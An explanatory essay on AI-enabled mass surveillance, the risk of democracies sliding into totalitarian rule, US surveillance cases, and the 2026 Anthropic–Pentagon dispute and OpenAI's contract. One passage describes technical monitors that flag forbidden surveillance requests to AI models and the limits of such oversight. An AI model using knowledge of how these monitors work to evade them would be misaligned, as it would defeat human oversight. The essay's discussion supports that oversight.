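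A balance of power makes it easier for a regime to lock in its rule over one country but harder to extend it to the whole world. Weapons like those that keep foreigners from freeing North Koreans would also keep a totalitarian superpower from conquering everybody else. As long as free countries remain, exiles have somewhere to go, officials can compare their own country with them, and rivals are ready to exploit a regime's mistakes.

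A takeover would therefore be most dangerous in the country that leads in AI. Forethought warns that very fast progress could give one country extreme dominance over all others, so that whoever seized power there could go on to control the world. Foreign pressure would then no longer threaten the regime. Forethought names the United States as the current leader and China as a possible later one. People elsewhere would therefore have as much reason as Americans to care whether American institutions could stop a coup.

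## How a democracy could slide into it, and what could stop that

A country can lose its democracy without a coup if an elected government gathers powers one at a time, giving a plausible reason for each, until nobody can vote it out. If AI surveillance makes this easier, totalitarian rule could be an attractor in the full sense, because countries would both drift towards it and struggle to leave it.

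### Do countries drift towards dictatorship?

V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies were in the majority. Research by Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021) suggests that only about one in five democracies avoid a breakdown once they start to decline, though those with strong courts do better.

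But many countries recover. Marina Nord and colleagues found that about half of declines since 1900, in democracies and autocracies alike, later turned into recoveries. Over the last thirty years the share was 73%, and most of the recovering countries ended up at least as democratic as before.

These figures show countries moving in both directions, which isn't what a strong attractor would produce. But they mostly cover ordinary authoritarian rule, since few of these countries ever became totalitarian. Most of the recoveries also happened before governments had cheap AI surveillance, so they don't show that recovery will stay as common.

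### The steps of a slide

A slide through surveillance would probably go something like this:

1. The government buys tools to deal with crime, borders or an emergency.
2. It joins databases that agencies used to keep apart.
3. Officials use the tools and data for new purposes, such as finding critics.
4. The government weakens the courts, journalists and watchdogs that could object.

The United States provided examples of each step in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that immigration officers were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces in the street. The app compares the scans with government photos, including those that border officers take of travellers. People who posed for a camera at an airport had no reason to expect their photos to be used this way.

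In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing their data. The Department of Homeland Security then connected SAVE, a system for checking immigrants' eligibility for benefits, to Social Security records, and let states use it to check their voter lists. In August the tax agency gave immigration officers the addresses of about 47,000 people. A federal judge ruled in November that this sharing was illegal, but the officers already had the addresses.

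Local police also expanded their use of surveillance tools. In May 2025, a Texas deputy searched more than 83,000 number plate cameras across the country for a woman, and gave the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said his office was worried about her safety.

Foreign students were among the first to face consequences for their opinions. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas. From June, student visa applicants had to make their accounts public. By August the department had revoked about 6,000 student visas, 200 to 300 of them for what it called support for terrorism.

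It isn't clear how much AI contributed to this. An immigration official testified in court that his analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names, mostly from a website that lists critics of Israel. Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish student whom masked agents arrested near Boston, had co-written an article in her university's newspaper under her own name, so officials could have found her without AI. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by targeting non-citizens for their political views.

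There are also signs of the fourth step. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a surveillance watchdog, leaving it with too few members to work normally. A year later FBI agents investigating a leak searched a Washington Post reporter's home and took her phone and laptops.

In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that spend months building a posting history, then join the private chats where people organise protests. He argues that the technology already exists and that only policy and budgets now prevent its use in this way.

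One step doesn't make the next inevitable. If each of the four steps had a 30% chance of happening once the previous one had, a country would complete all four less than 1% of the time. At 80% each, it would complete them 41% of the time. The later steps probably get easier as courts and journalists weaken, so the overall risk depends most on the early steps. In 2026, American judges were still ruling against the government, and the press was still reporting on it.

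### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But agencies argue that they don't need one for similar data that anybody can buy.

US government agencies buy data about people. In September 2025, 404 Media reported that the immigration agency ICE had bought access to a tool that tracks phones using location data from ordinary apps. In March 2026, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators that the bureau also buys commercially available data.

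These purchases avoid the main safeguard of a warrant, which is that police have to give a judge a reason to suspect a particular person. A location database covers millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything, and AI has made these databases much more useful.

### Does surveillance only grow?

People often describe surveillance as a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs made a similar argument about government in general, that it takes on new powers in an emergency and gives back only some of them afterwards.

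Several governments have given back quite a lot:

- After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress ended the programme in 2015. The NSA later abandoned its more limited replacement, and the legal power behind it lapsed in 2020.
- Britain scrapped its identity cards in 2010 and destroyed the hard disks that held the register.
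- In 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications.
- Austin in Texas and Evanston in Illinois ended their contracts for number plate cameras in 2025.

These cases refute the strict version of the claim, but some of the cuts didn't last. In 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a plan to search Americans' records for signs of terrorism, but parts of the research continued at the NSA. San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, but voters loosened the city's rules on other police technology in 2024. Several European countries kept their own versions of the law the court struck down.

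Surveillance shrank in these cases because someone exposed it, or because a court or an election forced a change. A country at the fourth step of the slide has lost much of this protection. The ratchet therefore describes democracies poorly, but it could become accurate once a government controls the courts and the press.

### The case for accepting more surveillance

People who support surveillance usually want protection from crime. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 46% of American adults thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, and 27% thought it would be bad. Some evidence supports them. In a 2019 review of forty years of research, Eric Piza and colleagues found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The effect was clearest in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime.

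The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more radical case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been harmless or mixed, but one day someone might draw a black ball, an invention that destroys civilisation by default. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials. Physics makes this impossible, but nobody knew that beforehand. Advances in biology might let a few people cause comparable harm.

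If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 attackers. If the police stopped 99% of them, 80 would still succeed. Stopping all but one would require a success rate of about 99.99%, which ordinary policing can't achieve. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and human officers check what it finds.

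Bostrom doesn't claim that such an invention exists, and he doesn't recommend building the panopticon now. He admits that it could help a despot stay in power, and that building one would be risky even if it were kept switched off. His argument is still hard to dismiss, because if a black ball turned up and nothing else could stop the attacks, most people would probably accept surveillance to avoid being killed.

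However, governments can often control the dangerous material instead of watching everyone. They restrict enriched uranium, for example, and companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a deadly virus. Bostrom discusses measures like these, but thinks they might not be enough for every invention.

Mass surveillance also has a poor record of stopping rare attacks. Ball recalls that after the Snowden leaks, the best success the NSA could credit to its phone records programme was catching one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. AI might do better, since Ball blames the agency's inability to analyse so much data for this record. But would-be mass murderers are even rarer than protest organisers, so false alarms would be a bigger problem.

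Surveillance that misses 1% of people would fail in Bostrom's example but could still ruin an opposition movement. To work, it would also have to cover every country, since attackers could move to any place without it. That would probably require something close to the world government Caplan fears. The case for total surveillance therefore depends on first showing that the particular danger is real and that narrower controls have failed.

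### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, a supplier to the US government, tried to limit surveillance. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The terms allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

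Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. If the government can legally buy everyone's location history, a promise to obey the law doesn't prevent much surveillance. He also said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. His argument was reasonable, because voters can't remove the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. But Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

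On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use an emergency law to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and said that no military contractor could do business with the company.

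### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI described its own deal with the department the next day. The deal allowed "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Critics found a gap, because the contract mentioned only "private information", which according to SiliconANGLE (2026) didn't cover personal data bought from brokers. Within days the two sides added a clause covering such data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also says that the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

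Some gaps remained in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. The wording published in Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) forbids "intentional" surveillance of Americans. Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, said the deal still allowed domestic surveillance. Fortune (2026) explains that he was referring to a presidential order that lets agencies collect communications abroad, which can include Americans' messages. Boaz Barak of OpenAI notes in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that the contract does not involve domestic agencies such as ICE and the FBI.

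Barak puts more trust in technical safeguards than in the wording. He argues they don't have to be perfect, because mass surveillance takes so many requests. If a monitor detected only 1% of forbidden requests, it would have a 99% chance of detecting at least one out of 500. But somebody has to see the alert and be free to act on it. OpenAI says it runs the models in its own cloud system and has staff involved. Anthropic had less control, since it couldn't see the military's requests or switch off a model it had delivered.

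### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising official policy, and that the law before her dealt with enemies who might sabotage military systems. She blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the department could choose another supplier.

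On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might stop working during an operation. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law describes.

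The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies can still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

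### Can a company's refusal bind a state?

Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from getting advanced AI, since OpenAI had a deal within a day. A government needs only one willing supplier. If five companies each had an 80% chance of refusing and decided independently, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 33%. The government could also run an open-weight model, which no company could withdraw.

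But the refusal drew public attention to data purchases, and OpenAI then got a written limit on them that its first contract had lacked. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. If workers at every leading company took the same position, a government might have to use worse models or wait for better ones, which would give opponents time to pass a law.

It matters more whether the government can punish a company for refusing. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Another company might now drop its restrictions before anybody asks, and the public would never hear about it. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said after the deal that the world shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies. A law against the surveillance itself would apply to every supplier and to the agencies that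 OpenAI's contract doesn't cover.

### What the law forbids and who enforces it

A law helps only if someone outside the government can find out about a violation and make it stop.

| Rule | What it limits | Who enforces it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment, United States | Unreasonable searches | Courts, when someone brings a case | Data that agencies buy |
| AI Act, European Union | Live facial recognition by police in public places | National regulators and courts | National security |
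| Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries | Spyware exports without a licence | Each exporting government | Members decide whom to license |
| Executive order of 2023, United States | Federal use of risky commercial spyware | The president and the agencies | Any president can cancel it |

Americans often can't challenge secret surveillance in court because they can't prove it affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case by lawyers, journalists and rights groups for roughly that reason. Congress could close this gap for data the government buys by requiring a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do that in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana passed its own version in 2025, but a state law doesn't bind the FBI.

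The EU's AI Act is stricter on paper. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public, except to find victims of crimes such as kidnapping, prevent an imminent attack or locate suspects in serious crimes. Even in those cases, police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. The Act also bans companies and governments from building face databases by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet.

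The act has looser rules for searching recorded footage, the method Russian police used to find Yevgeny Yesenov the day after a rally. It doesn't cover systems that governments use only for defence or national security, so a government that calls protesters a security threat may try to avoid the act altogether. Each country also decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies. In 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, which many lawyers thought broke EU law. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, and the police announced that they wouldn't punish the marchers.

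Spyware controls depend even more on the governments that benefit from the trade. The Wassenaar countries agree on a list of products that need an export licence, but each decides which exports to approve. Israel, where NSO makes Pegasus, uses the same list but isn't a member. The United States restricted American sales of technology to NSO in 2021, and Joe Biden's 2023 order stopped agencies from using spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had misused. But the order didn't ban all spyware, and in August 2025 ICE revived a paused $2 million contract with Paragon, which makes the spyware Graphite.

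### Acting before the system exists

Resistance is easiest while people can still win a vote. On a seven-member city council, four members can end a camera contract, and residents can try to persuade them without hiding from the police. Buyers and sellers of surveillance data can also give way under fairly mild pressure. In late 2025, a company owned by several airlines said it would stop selling passenger records to the government after members of Congress objected.

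Deletion rules can protect people even if a worse government comes to power later. Flock, the largest American supplier of number plate cameras, normally keeps its records for 30 days. New Hampshire requires police to delete a scan within three minutes unless it matches a vehicle they are looking for. A new governor there could repeal that law with the legislature's help, but couldn't use the deleted scans to find out where people had driven the year before.
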